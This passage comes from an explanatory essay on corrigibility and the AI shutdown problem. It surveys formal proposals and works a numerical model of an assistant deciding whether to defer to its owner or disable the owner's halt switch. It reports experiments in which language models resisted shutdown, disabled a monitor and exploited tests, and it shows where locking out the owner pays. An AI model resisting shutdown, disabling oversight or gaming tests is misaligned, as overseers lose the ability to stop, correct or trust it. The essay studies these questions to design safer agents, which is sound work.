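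### Learning that people want the off switch to work

In a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for basing deference on what the agent has learned about its overseer's wishes. He describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. When the overseer presses "off", the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to, and it doesn't have to infer that its plan was bad.

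The agent could be wrong about what the overseer wants, but Christiano thinks it can easily predict that the overseer wants to be able to stop it. An agent needs to know little about a person's values to work out that they want a robot to stop when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. The assistant might be only 60 per cent sure about a merge and still be nearly certain that the owner wants the halt button to work.

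Christiano also expects the prediction to improve as agents become more capable. He argues that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising such a plan, so an agent clever enough to manipulate its overseer should also know that the overseer would object. By contrast, an agent that deferred only to serve its own long-term values would become the overseer's adversary if those values differed even slightly from the overseer's. Christiano sees the same weakness in assistance games, because the agent's model of how people reveal their values will inevitably contain errors.

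The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He is responding to a theorem by Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, that agents will try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed if they expect to do better with it unpressed. The theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it interfered with the button.

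Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, as in the argument from uncertainty. It also makes preventing the shutdown disobedient, and an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to that. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

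The point about disobedience still holds when the agent has nothing left to learn, but it doesn't establish how much the agent would care about obeying. Thorstad is mainly concerned with requests made to avert an existential catastrophe, where even modest concern for people might be enough for the agent to obey. An assistant that locks the owner out before any request arrives hasn't disobeyed one, so to leave the halt button alone, it would also have to care about the owner's ability to make requests.

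### When the agent thinks the wish is mistaken

Suppose the assistant concludes that the owner would be better off without the halt button, because the owner stops more good merges than bad ones. Whether the owner's wish for control still counts depends on which of the owner's preferences the assistant serves.

Christiano's agent serves the preferences its owner has now, so it stops when told to, even if it predicts that the owner will regret it. A commenter on the essay describes a different agent, which aims to do what people would want if they knew everything relevant that it knows. That agent would treat the owner's wish for control as evidence about the owner's real interests, and would give the wish no weight if it expected a better-informed owner to drop it. Its deference could then end in the way Yudkowsky describes.

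Christiano claims only that an agent serving people's present wishes will be corrigible if they want it to be. If a hurried owner told the assistant not to maintain the halt button, the assistant would have no further reason to keep it working. The owner also has other present wishes, such as having the merge finished by Friday. If the assistant simply adds these wishes up, a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh the wish for control. So when the assistant disagrees with the owner, a learned wish for control will keep it deferring only if the designer has already decided that present wishes count and that this one counts for a lot.

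The wish may also be harder to learn than Christiano suggests. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider robots that learn from people's choices between pairs of options, a common way of training language models. People want a shutdown only when they have asked for one. If the data don't record whether they had asked, the robot learns to prefer whichever outcome people chose more often, and will try either to block shutdowns or to cause them. An agent that already understands what a halt button is for can easily predict the wish, but the data must at least show when someone pressed the button. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building in the preference for shutdown only on request.

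### Ranking deference above everything else

The obvious way to build in deference is to give the robot a utility bonus for following a shutdown instruction, larger than anything it could gain by ignoring the instruction. If ignoring a halt could gain the assistant up to 10 units of utility per job, the bonus must be more than 10 for one job and more than 500 for fifty. An infinite bonus would be large enough for any number of jobs, but every outcome in which the assistant complied would have the same infinite value, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer a good merge to a bad one.

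Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking. The robot first compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to this priority, which no amount of success at the task can outweigh.

Strict rankings of goals work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot whose first rule was never to kill anyone might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is a better candidate for the top goal, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, just as a pilot stands ready to take over from an autopilot. Even so, an assistant that ranked a working halt button first might spend all its time making the button slightly more reliable.

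Aran Nayebi's agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has five separately scored objectives. In order of priority, it waits for the person's decision, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible changes and does its task. Their weights, *α*₁ to *α*₅, are finite but far enough apart to have the effect of a ranking. Waiting scores 1 and not waiting scores −1, so waiting adds 2*α*₁ to the total. The most the agent could gain by not waiting is 2*α*₃ from truthfulness, *α*₄ from caution and 2*Bα*₅ from the task, whose value lies between −*B* and *B*. Halving both sides gives the condition

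$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5$$

If *B* is 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy this. With these weights, waiting adds 86, and the task can offset at most 20 of that, even if the assistant is certain that the owner is about to make a mistake.

To get this guarantee, the agent has to wait every time it can, which was not the best policy in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. His own agent benefits the person on average, but only if the person is vigilant and stopping is safe, as Carey and Everitt require.

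Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, remove the task from the agent's goals. Their agent's only aim is to empower a particular person, its principal, to understand, guide and correct it. It draws cats when asked because instructions are one way the principal corrects it. If the principal tells it to throw out all the food in the pantry and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, it has failed.

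This agent has no separate idea of the principal's interests that could lead it to judge the principal's control a mistake. It also has no reason to refuse a harmful order. Potham and Harms count a refusal to write Holocaust denial as a failure of corrigibility, so they want principals to be certified and some actions to be technically limited even when the principal orders them. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

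### Removing the gain from resistance

A designer can also leave the agent's task as its goal and change how the agent evaluates being stopped. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, does this for nearly any goal in four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any shutdown or change of goal, so that it gains nothing by spending effort on other ways to prevent one.
2. For each action, predict how well the agent would do under its original goal if it refused.
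3. Reward the agent with that prediction as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses. It then has no later reward to protect.
4. Add a small bonus, *δ*, for accepting.

The new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

where *s* is the agent's situation, *a*₀ is the action combined with refusal and *a*₁ is the same action combined with acceptance. *Q*_G is the expected total reward under the original goal.

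Suppose the assistant's original goal is only to complete the merge, which is worth 10. The owner halts half of all merges, locking the owner out wastes effort worth 1, and *δ* is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Merge and refuse any halt | 10 | 10 |
| Lock the owner out, then merge, accepting any halt | 9 | 9.1 |
| Merge and accept any halt | 5 | 10.1 |

The transformed assistant starts the merge directly and lets the owner stop it. It does this even if it is certain that the owner wants the merge, or even if it doesn't care what the owner wants.

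Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce the agent's performance until someone requests a change, provided that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent holds. The transformation doesn't discourage ways of preventing a halt that have no downside for the agent, so designers have to make sure that interfering always has one. The agent can also do damage before anyone stops it.

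The prediction assumes that no halt takes effect, so the assistant would ignore the harm an interruption might do. It could start a merge that would corrupt both databases if the owner stopped it halfway. Hudson says the original goal can deal with such harms. For the merge, the designer might have to reward the assistant for backing up the databases first, whether or not it expected a halt.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time under the ordinary goal and 1.0 per cent under the transformed one. They cheated on about nine tasks in ten under either goal.

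### Preferences that leave some outcomes unranked

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) removes the agent's preference for running longer. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", which means the agent can prefer one course of events to another only if it runs for the same time in both. Its preferences are incomplete, which differs from indifference because slightly improving one of two options with different running times need not make the agent prefer it.

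Thornley argues that an agent like this would not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. He says a competent agent never regards either outcome as certain, so it is choosing between gambles over the same possible lengths. He argues that it won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. The following table uses his numbers, with merges in place of paperclips. Resisting takes up the time of one merge.

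| | Merges if stopped early | Merges if stopped later | Chance of being stopped early | Expected merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected merges resists. Thornley's agent allows the shutdown, because allowing is better by one merge whichever length occurs.

This result depends on resistance always using some resources. Thornley discusses an agent that blocks the shutdown button without using extra resources, because the most convenient site for its factory is on top of the button, and suggests having several ways to stop the agent. In another exception, the agent treats surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence that it is powerful and will achieve more later. Resisting then looks better for the longer run, and the proof no longer applies. Thornley expects such an agent to put very few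 resources into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be stronger evidence of power.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. He discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents trained on Thornley's principle collect coins in a small grid. The agents choose at random between short and long runs, and would still do so however many more coins a long run offered. Thorstad compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying tax. Thornley replies to a similar example that this reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the two events. A taxpayer would rather stay out of jail, but Thornley's agent doesn't prefer a longer run.

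That answers the charge of irrationality, but the agents still perform worse. To let his agents make long-term investments, Thornley has them add up their expected utility for each possible length of time before shutdown, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose one plan is worth 2 whether or not the owner stops the assistant today, and another is worth 0 if the owner stops it and 5 if not. The totals are 4 and 5, so the assistant picks the second plan even if it is 99 per cent sure that the owner will stop it today.

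Benavoli and colleagues also call for incomplete preferences, but in the person. Someone who values both speed and privacy may be unable to compare two plans. If forced to choose, they may pick one plan today and the other tomorrow. The robot will take this for unreliability, which gives it less reason to defer. Letting the person say that they can't compare the plans solves this, but the robot must still be uncertain to defer to a person who does make mistakes. The only part of their scheme that doesn't depend on what the robot has left to learn is the priority it gives to shutdown.

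### What this would mean for prior preferences

Nobody appears to have built any of these proposals into an active inference agent, so what follows is inferred from how expected free energy works.

The owner's wish for control would be a hidden state that the assistant learns about, and the assistant would prefer the owner to be satisfied that the wish is respected. Once the assistant is sure of the wish, asking about it has no epistemic value, but respecting it still has pragmatic value. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 preferences as before, an action that would certainly upset the owner scores about 2.2 worse than one that wouldn't. This penalty is finite, but it stays the same however much the assistant learns.

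A ranking is harder to express. If each job carries a preference of nine to one for success, a preference for obeying a halt would need odds of more than 9⁵⁰ to one, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, to outweigh fifty jobs. Giving an ignored halt a preference of zero makes its penalty infinite, so every plan with any chance of an ignored halt would score infinitely badly, and the assistant couldn't choose between such plans. It would need a separate score for deference, which it compared before considering the task or epistemic value. That score would also have to cover the owner's access, since an assistant that merely preferred not to see itself ignore a halt could lock the owner out. If the assistant had a single target instead, its only prior preference would be for the owner's power to correct it.

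Under Hudson's transformation, the assistant would use the recursive search to predict the expected free energy each action would have if the assistant refused any halt. It would score the action by that prediction, minus a small amount for accepting a halt. It would then pick the action with the lowest score, without planning to protect later scores.

Thornley's agent could not have a single preference distribution, because one distribution ranks every pair of outcomes. It would need a separate distribution for each length of run, with no comparison between them. Epistemic value would also have to be compared only between runs of the same length. Longer runs usually bring more information, so an assistant that compared information gain across lengths would have a reason to avoid being stopped even if its preferences gave it none.

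### Language models told to stop

Experiments with language models show how reliably current training makes systems accept shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. In Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time without an instruction to allow it. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

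Some of the resistance may have been confusion. A team at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting once the instructions explained exactly how to shut down. But Benavoli and colleagues point to another of Schlatter's findings, that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take precedence over the user's, so a model that ranked shutdown first should not have resisted more.

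Newer models do better in a larger test. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of software work and checked whether the model stopped. They used 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). They tested seven models on each record, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, for a total of 63,000 trials. In these trials, the models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

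Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set without the signature check. In another test, they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response to these requests was to carry on. The first four columns of figures below give the percentage of trials in which each model failed to stop.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by a hidden request |
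|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Training can evidently make a model strongly disposed to stop without any of the formal schemes above, but the disposition varies with the setting. Qwen failed to stop about thirteen times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. A model can also be too willing to stop. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones.

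Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of them came after the model had confirmed the signature. The most common reason models gave there was that the task came first, which accounted for about 26 per cent of the failures the researchers classified. In another 18.5 per cent, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like a slip than resistance.

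These experiments don't test whether a model defers because it is uncertain, since the researchers didn't vary how much the models knew about what the person wanted or how reliable the person was. A model may stop because it has learned to obey or because it takes the request as evidence that stopping is best, and its behavior would look the same in both cases. The signature check doesn't distinguish these explanations either, because a genuine request is both a better reason to obey and better evidence that stopping is best. Biyani and colleagues also note that they tested only how models respond once a request arrives. A model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant.

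To test whether deference comes from uncertainty, an experiment would vary what the model already knew and keep the request the same. For example, one group of models could read a long record of the owner's decisions about merges, while another group read none. The same owner, with a known rate of mistakes, would then halt the same job for both groups. If deference comes from uncertainty, the models that read the record should stop less often when it favours the merge. If models accept correction because they were built to, the record should make no difference.

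## Does learning from a person require obeying them? An example with numbers

When a person says yes or no to a plan, the answer gives the agent information, and it may also determine whether the agent goes ahead. The off-switch theorems don't separate these effects, because every answer the robot can get in the off-switch game is binding. A small numerical model can show how much each effect is worth. The model and its figures are invented for illustration.

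Suppose the firm has several projects of one type, such as merging pairs of databases. Either they are all worth +10 each to the owner or they are all worth −10 each. The assistant initially thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the value is +10. It tries to do what is best for the owner, but it never sees how a finished project turned out, so the owner's answers are its only evidence. Those answers are right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent.

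For each project, the assistant can do one of three things:

- Act at once. It finishes before the owner can respond, so it gets no answer.
- Defer. The owner says yes or no, and the answer takes effect.
- Leave the project alone, which is worth 0, the same as being switched off. It gets no answer in this case either.

This example is close to the two-probability version of the off-switch game in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, but it keeps the sizes of the gain and the loss and lets the assistant continue learning.

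### One project

Let *p* be the assistant's belief that the projects are worth +10. Acting at once is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$$

which is 2 when *p* is 0.6. If the assistant defers, there are four possible cases:

| | Owner says yes | Owner says no |
|---|---|---|
| Project worth +10 | probability 0.54, result +10 | probability 0.06, result 0 |
| Project worth −10 | probability 0.04, result −10 | probability 0.36, result 0 |

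Deferring is therefore worth 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. For any *p*, it is worth

$$9p - (1-p) = 10(p-0.1)$$

Acting is better than deferring when 20*p* − 10 is greater than 10*p* − 1, which is true when *p* is above 0.9, the owner's reliability. When *p* is below 0.1, the assistant does best to leave the project alone without asking.

If the owner is right with probability *r*, deferring is worth 10(*p* + *r* − 1) and acting is worth 10(*p* − *r*) more, so acting is better only when *p* is greater than *r*. This matches the condition that Wängberg and colleagues found for equal stakes and equal reliability.

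### After one approval

At 60 per cent the assistant defers. If the owner says yes, Bayes' rule raises its belief to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.54}{0.58} \approx 0.931$$

Acting on the next project is now worth 10(2 × 0.931 − 1) = 8.62, and deferring is worth 10(0.931 − 0.1) = 8.31, so an assistant that plans one step ahead stops deferring after a single yes. (These figures and the ones below use unrounded beliefs.)

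The difference of 0.31 comes from the possibility that the owner says no. A no would cancel the earlier yes and return the assistant to 60 per cent, where it still expects a project to be worth 2. The assistant puts the probability of a no at 0.155, so it expects to lose 0.155 × 2 = 0.31 by having to obey.

### Two projects left

Now let the assistant plan over two remaining projects, starting from its belief of 0.931. If it acts on both without asking, it expects 2 × 8.62 = 17.24. The alternative is to defer once more and then choose on the updated belief:

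1. It defers on the next project, which is worth 8.31.
2. The owner says yes with probability 0.931 × 0.9 + 0.069 × 0.1 = 0.845. The assistant's belief rises to 0.838 / 0.845 = 0.992, so it acts on the last project, which is worth 9.84.
3. The owner says no with probability 0.155. The assistant's belief falls to 0.093 / 0.155 = 0.6, so it defers on the last project, which is worth 5.
4. On average the last project is worth 0.845 × 9.84 + 0.155 × 5 = 9.09.
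5. The total is 8.31 + 9.09 = 17.40.

Deferring once more raises the total expected value by 0.16. Being bound by the answer lowers the expected value of the next project by 0.31, but what the assistant learns raises the value of the last one by 0.47, from 8.62 to 9.09. A one-step planner considers only the next project and leaves out that gain, so planning further ahead makes this assistant defer for longer.

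Wei similarly defines the value of information by comparing the best possible planner with one that plans as if it would never update its beliefs. Here the second planner would act on both projects, so the difference is again 0.16. Sophisticated inference could find the better plan, since the branch in which the owner says no has a probability well above the usual pruning threshold of 1/16.

### Hearing the answer without having to obey it

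Suppose the assistant can disable the switch and still hear what the owner thinks. It asks about the next project and gets the same answers with the same probabilities. It goes ahead after a yes, and also after a no, because it is then 60 per cent sure and acting is still worth 2. The next project is therefore worth 8.62, the same as if the assistant had not asked.

The answer still helps with the last project. The assistant acts after a yes and asks again after a no. This time it follows the answer, because another no would lower its belief to 0.143. The last project is still worth 9.09, and the total is 17.71.

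| Plan, starting from a belief of 0.931 | Next project | Last project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer on both | 8.31 | 8.31 | 16.62 |
| Act on both without asking | 8.62 | 8.62 | 17.24 |
| Defer once, then choose | 8.31 | 9.09 | 17.40 |
| Disable the switch and keep hearing answers | 8.62 | 9.09 | 17.71 |

If the assistant disables the switch, it gets all the benefit of learning and avoids the loss from obeying. The value of information therefore gives it a reason to listen to the owner, but a reason to keep the switch only if removing the switch also removes the answers. In that case the assistant would compare 17.40 with 17.24 and keep the switch.

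An owner who finds that the assistant has locked them out may well stop replying. If the assistant thinks the owner will keep answering with probability *q* and otherwise say nothing more, disabling the switch is worth 17.24 + 0.47*q*. This is less than 17.40 when *q* is below about one third. At this belief, the assistant would therefore keep the switch only if it thought the owner was at least about twice as likely to fall silent as to keep answering.

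The owner might also answer less honestly. Benavoli and colleagues show that the person in their signalling game has no incentive to lie, but that person knows the robot is trying to maximise the person's utility. An owner who has just lost access to the halt button may no longer believe the assistant is trying to serve them, and might then exaggerate to get a result.

Disabling the switch may also take effort or carry some risk. If these reduce the expected value of disabling it by more than 0.31, the assistant defers again. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions such a penalty as one way to make its model more complex, but leaves it for future work.

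The figure of 0.31 holds only if the assistant can finish a project before the owner can respond. If the owner can halt any project while the switch works, keeping the switch means deferring on both projects, which is worth 16.62. The assistant would then disable the switch unless the penalty for doing so exceeded 17.71 − 16.62 = 1.09. Each additional project raises this threshold by nearly 1, because an owner who is wrong one time in ten loses 1 per project on average.

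At the starting belief of 60 per cent, the assistant gains nothing on the next project from being free to ignore the owner, because it would act after a yes and leave the project alone after a no anyway. The same is true for any belief between 10 and 90 per cent. Within that range, an observer could not tell this assistant from one that has to obey.

### An owner who never errs

If the owner is always right, one answer removes all the assistant's doubt. Starting again from 0.931, with two projects left:

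- If the answer binds the assistant, it carries out the next project with probability 0.931, and only when the project is worth +10. The next project is therefore worth 9.31. It then knows the value of the last project, which is also worth 9.31. The total is 18.62.
- If the answer doesn't bind the assistant, a yes raises its belief to 1 and it acts. A no lowers its belief to 0 and it leaves the project alone. Both projects are again worth 9.31, for a total of 18.62.

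The assistant always wants to do what the owner says, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch. The answers are still valuable, since acting on both projects without asking is worth only 17.24.

At a belief of 0.931, the assistant would also willingly follow the next answer of an owner who was right 95 per cent of the time, but after one more approval its belief would exceed 0.95 and it would no longer do so. If the assistant keeps learning, its belief will eventually exceed the reliability of any owner who sometimes errs.

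### Why more projects bring only a little more consultation

The assistant has to decide when it has heard enough. The US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University studied this problem during the Second World War, and Wald (1945) gave the classic treatment in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of the evidence for one hypothesis over the other and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower threshold, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

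In the assistant's case, the running total is the logarithm of the odds that the projects are worth +10. Each yes adds ln 9, about 2.2, and each no subtracts the same amount. A yes and a no cancel out, so the assistant's belief depends only on the number of yeses minus the number of noes. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test.

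The best thresholds depend on the loss from each observation and the loss from a mistake. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, an online economics lecture, works through an example in which either mistake adds 25 to the total loss and each observation adds 1.25. The best rule is to keep observing while the belief is between 0.256 and 0.794, which takes 3.34 observations on average. Doubling the loss per observation reduces the average to 1.49. One more observation can reduce the expected loss from a mistake by at most 4.24, so if each observation adds more than that, the best rule is to decide at once.

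When the assistant should stop asking depends only on the ratio of the penalty for deferring to the losses from a wrong belief, so doubling the losses has the same effect as halving the penalty. A longer horizon has roughly this effect. If the assistant settles on the wrong belief, it loses 10 on every remaining project, but deferring once more never reduces its payoff by more than about 1, however many projects remain. So the more projects there are, the more certain it should be before it stops asking.

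Backward induction gives exactly when the assistant stops deferring. When its belief is 0.931, it defers if at least two projects remain. After another yes, its belief is 0.992 and it defers only if at least 18 remain. After one more, its belief is 0.999 and it defers only if at least about 150 remain. Each extra yes divides the odds that the assistant is wrong by nine, so the next answer is much less likely to correct a mistake, and the assistant needs far more remaining projects to make up for what it expects to lose by deferring.

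The number of deferrals therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of projects. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, in *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection*, restate a result by Herman Chernoff that gives the rate. If a wrong decision loses 1 and each observation has a small cost *c*, the lowest possible expected total cost is about

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0}{D_0} + \frac{\pi_1}{D_1}\right) c\,\ln\frac{1}{c}$$

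*π*₀ and *π*₁ are the starting probabilities of the two hypotheses. *D*₀ and *D*₁ are the average amounts of evidence an observation provides when each hypothesis is true. Nearly all of this total comes from the observations, so dividing it by *c* gives the approximate number of observations.

In the model, both values of *D* are 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76. Compared with someone who knew the truth, the assistant loses 1 on average each time it defers and 10 on each project if it reaches the wrong conclusion. For *T* projects, *c* is therefore about 1/(10*T*), and the expected number of deferrals is about ln(10*T*)/1.76. Exact calculation for an assistant that starts at 60 per cent gives similar numbers:

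| Projects | Average number of deferrals | Approximation from Chernoff's result | Share of projects on which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.5% |

An assistant that plans over 1,000 projects thus defers about twice as many times as one that plans over ten, but it handles about 994 of them without the owner. An appendix to *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* predicts something similar for two agents that learn from an imperfect supervisor. They ask for supervision at first, then gradually stop as they become sure of their task. The paper suggests limiting how far learning can move the agents from their initial settings, though this would also limit how well they could adapt to a particular owner.

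The assistant stops asking because it has to obey the answers. If it could ignore them and asking had no downside, it would never have a reason to stop listening. But the more confident it became, the more objections in a row it would need to change its mind. Starting from a belief of 99.9 per cent, it would leave a project alone only after four objections in a row.

### What the model leaves out

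The assistant never sees the results of its work. If it did, it would learn more by acting than by asking. From a belief of 0.931, it could act on the next project for an expected 8.62, see whether the owner was better off, and act on the last project only if so, for an expected 9.31. The total of 17.93 is higher than for any plan in the table above, and the owner's answers would not raise it. At the starting belief of 60 per cent, with two projects left, the assistant would still do better to defer first, for an expected total of 10.58 against 8 for acting first.

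The owner's errors are also independent, so the assistant can become more reliable than the owner. A real owner may repeat the same mistake about this type of project. If the owner always gave the same answer, the assistant would learn nothing from a second yes. Deferring would then be worth exactly as much as acting, since the owner would approve every later project. The assistant would have no reason to remove the switch, but it would also never find out that the owner was wrong.

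The example also assumes that the assistant knows how much is at stake. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that learns only from a person's choices between options can work out the order of the person's preferences but not their exact strength. The strength matters here because if a bad project lost 100 instead of 10, the assistant should defer on a single project until it was 98.9 per cent sure, rather than 90 per cent. An assistant that had learned only which projects the owner prefers could not tell which threshold to use.

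This example has only one thing to learn, with two possible values. By contrast, *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an assistant for the video game Minecraft that has to help with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. With that many possibilities, an assistant could be sure about one type of project and know very little about the next, so it might keep consulting the owner for much longer than the table suggests.

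The example assumes that the owner can answer every question without any loss of time, and knows everything about the projects that the assistant knows. *The Oversight Game* examines when to apply oversight if a person doesn't have enough time to oversee every decision. If the assistant knew something the owner didn't, as in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, it could have good reason to act alone at a belief well below 0.9.

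When there is more than one assistant, an assistant can defer more to a person who is less reliable. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* examines two agents that are unsure whether their interests conflict. For some beliefs, one agent becomes more willing to act under supervision as the person becomes less rational, because its best choice depends on what the other agent does.

Finally, the owner's wishes never change, and the assistant does not value learning for its own sake. If it expected the owner to change their mind, or received an information bonus for every answer, it might have a reason to keep asking after the thousandth project.

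## Does learning from a person ever finish?

An agent that defers because it is uncertain keeps deferring only while it expects evidence that could change what it does. Suppose the assistant in the numerical example is still 60 per cent sure about a project, but the owner now answers at random. The assistant gains nothing by waiting, as with the off switch that goes off at random, so it acts even though it is as unsure as it was when it chose to defer.

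Uncertainty is reducible if the agent expects evidence that would lower it, and irreducible if not. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that the information term in an active inference agent's score can mix the two, because part of it can come from chance and not shrink as data accumulate. A high score for asking the owner is therefore weak evidence that the assistant still has something to learn about them.

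### What behaviour cannot reveal

An agent may never remove all its uncertainty about a person's wishes, even if it can watch them forever. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which is what they want, and a planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns those wants into actions. The agent sees only the resulting behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

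Suppose the owner always approves merges of customer lists and always halts merges that involve the payroll. At least three accounts fit:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| Customer merges but not payroll merges | Picks the better option |
| Payroll merges but not customer merges | Picks the worse option |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |

As with the owner's Friday approvals, the assistant can't tell these accounts apart by watching more decisions.

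The obvious remedy is to favour the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an account, and argue that in any reasonable programming language this doesn't help:

1. Every account that fits has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn that program into an account in which the person wants nothing, or wants exactly whatever they happen to do. These empty accounts are therefore among the simplest.
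3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few instructions. An account in which the owner chooses well is thus about as simple as one in which they want the opposite and choose badly.

They argue, less formally, that an account most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is.

The agent needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people want or how well they choose that no observation can supply. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The numerical example also includes one, that the owner is right 90 per cent of the time. If the designer had written 10 per cent, the owner's first yes would have lowered the assistant's belief from 0.6 to 0.14.

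Asking the owner directly doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the assistant can use it only by assuming something about how answers relate to wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

This kind of uncertainty gives the assistant no reason to defer. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the first account in the table and 40 per cent to the second. It already knows that the owner would approve a customer merge, and it expects the merge to be worth 2. Hearing the owner say yes would change nothing, so it gains nothing by waiting. It has finished learning from the owner, even though it still sees a 40 per cent chance that it is doing harm.

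### Wishes that change

Even with a workable assumption about the owner, the assistant may never finish learning, because what it has learned can go out of date. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance between one project and the next that the value switches from +10 to −10 or back. If the assistant's belief is *p*, then one project later it is 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). If two approvals have made the assistant 99.2 per cent sure, its confidence falls to 94.3 per cent by the next project and to 89.8 per cent by the one after. The 89.8 per cent is below the owner's reliability of 90 per cent, so a one-step planner asks again after two rounds without an answer.

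However many approvals this assistant receives, its belief never rises above 99.4 per cent, and it has to keep asking about at least every second project. When the owner's wishes were fixed, an assistant with 1,000 projects asked about only 0.5 per cent of them. The result depends on how often the owner's wishes change. If the chance of a switch is 0.5 per cent, the assistant can go 21 rounds without asking before its belief drops below 90 per cent.

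Hudson lists changing wishes among the main reasons for wanting to alter an AI system's goal later, and notes that information from the system itself may change those wishes. But the owner's changing wishes prolong deference only if the assistant's goal takes account of the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. An assistant that serves her original wishes would refuse.

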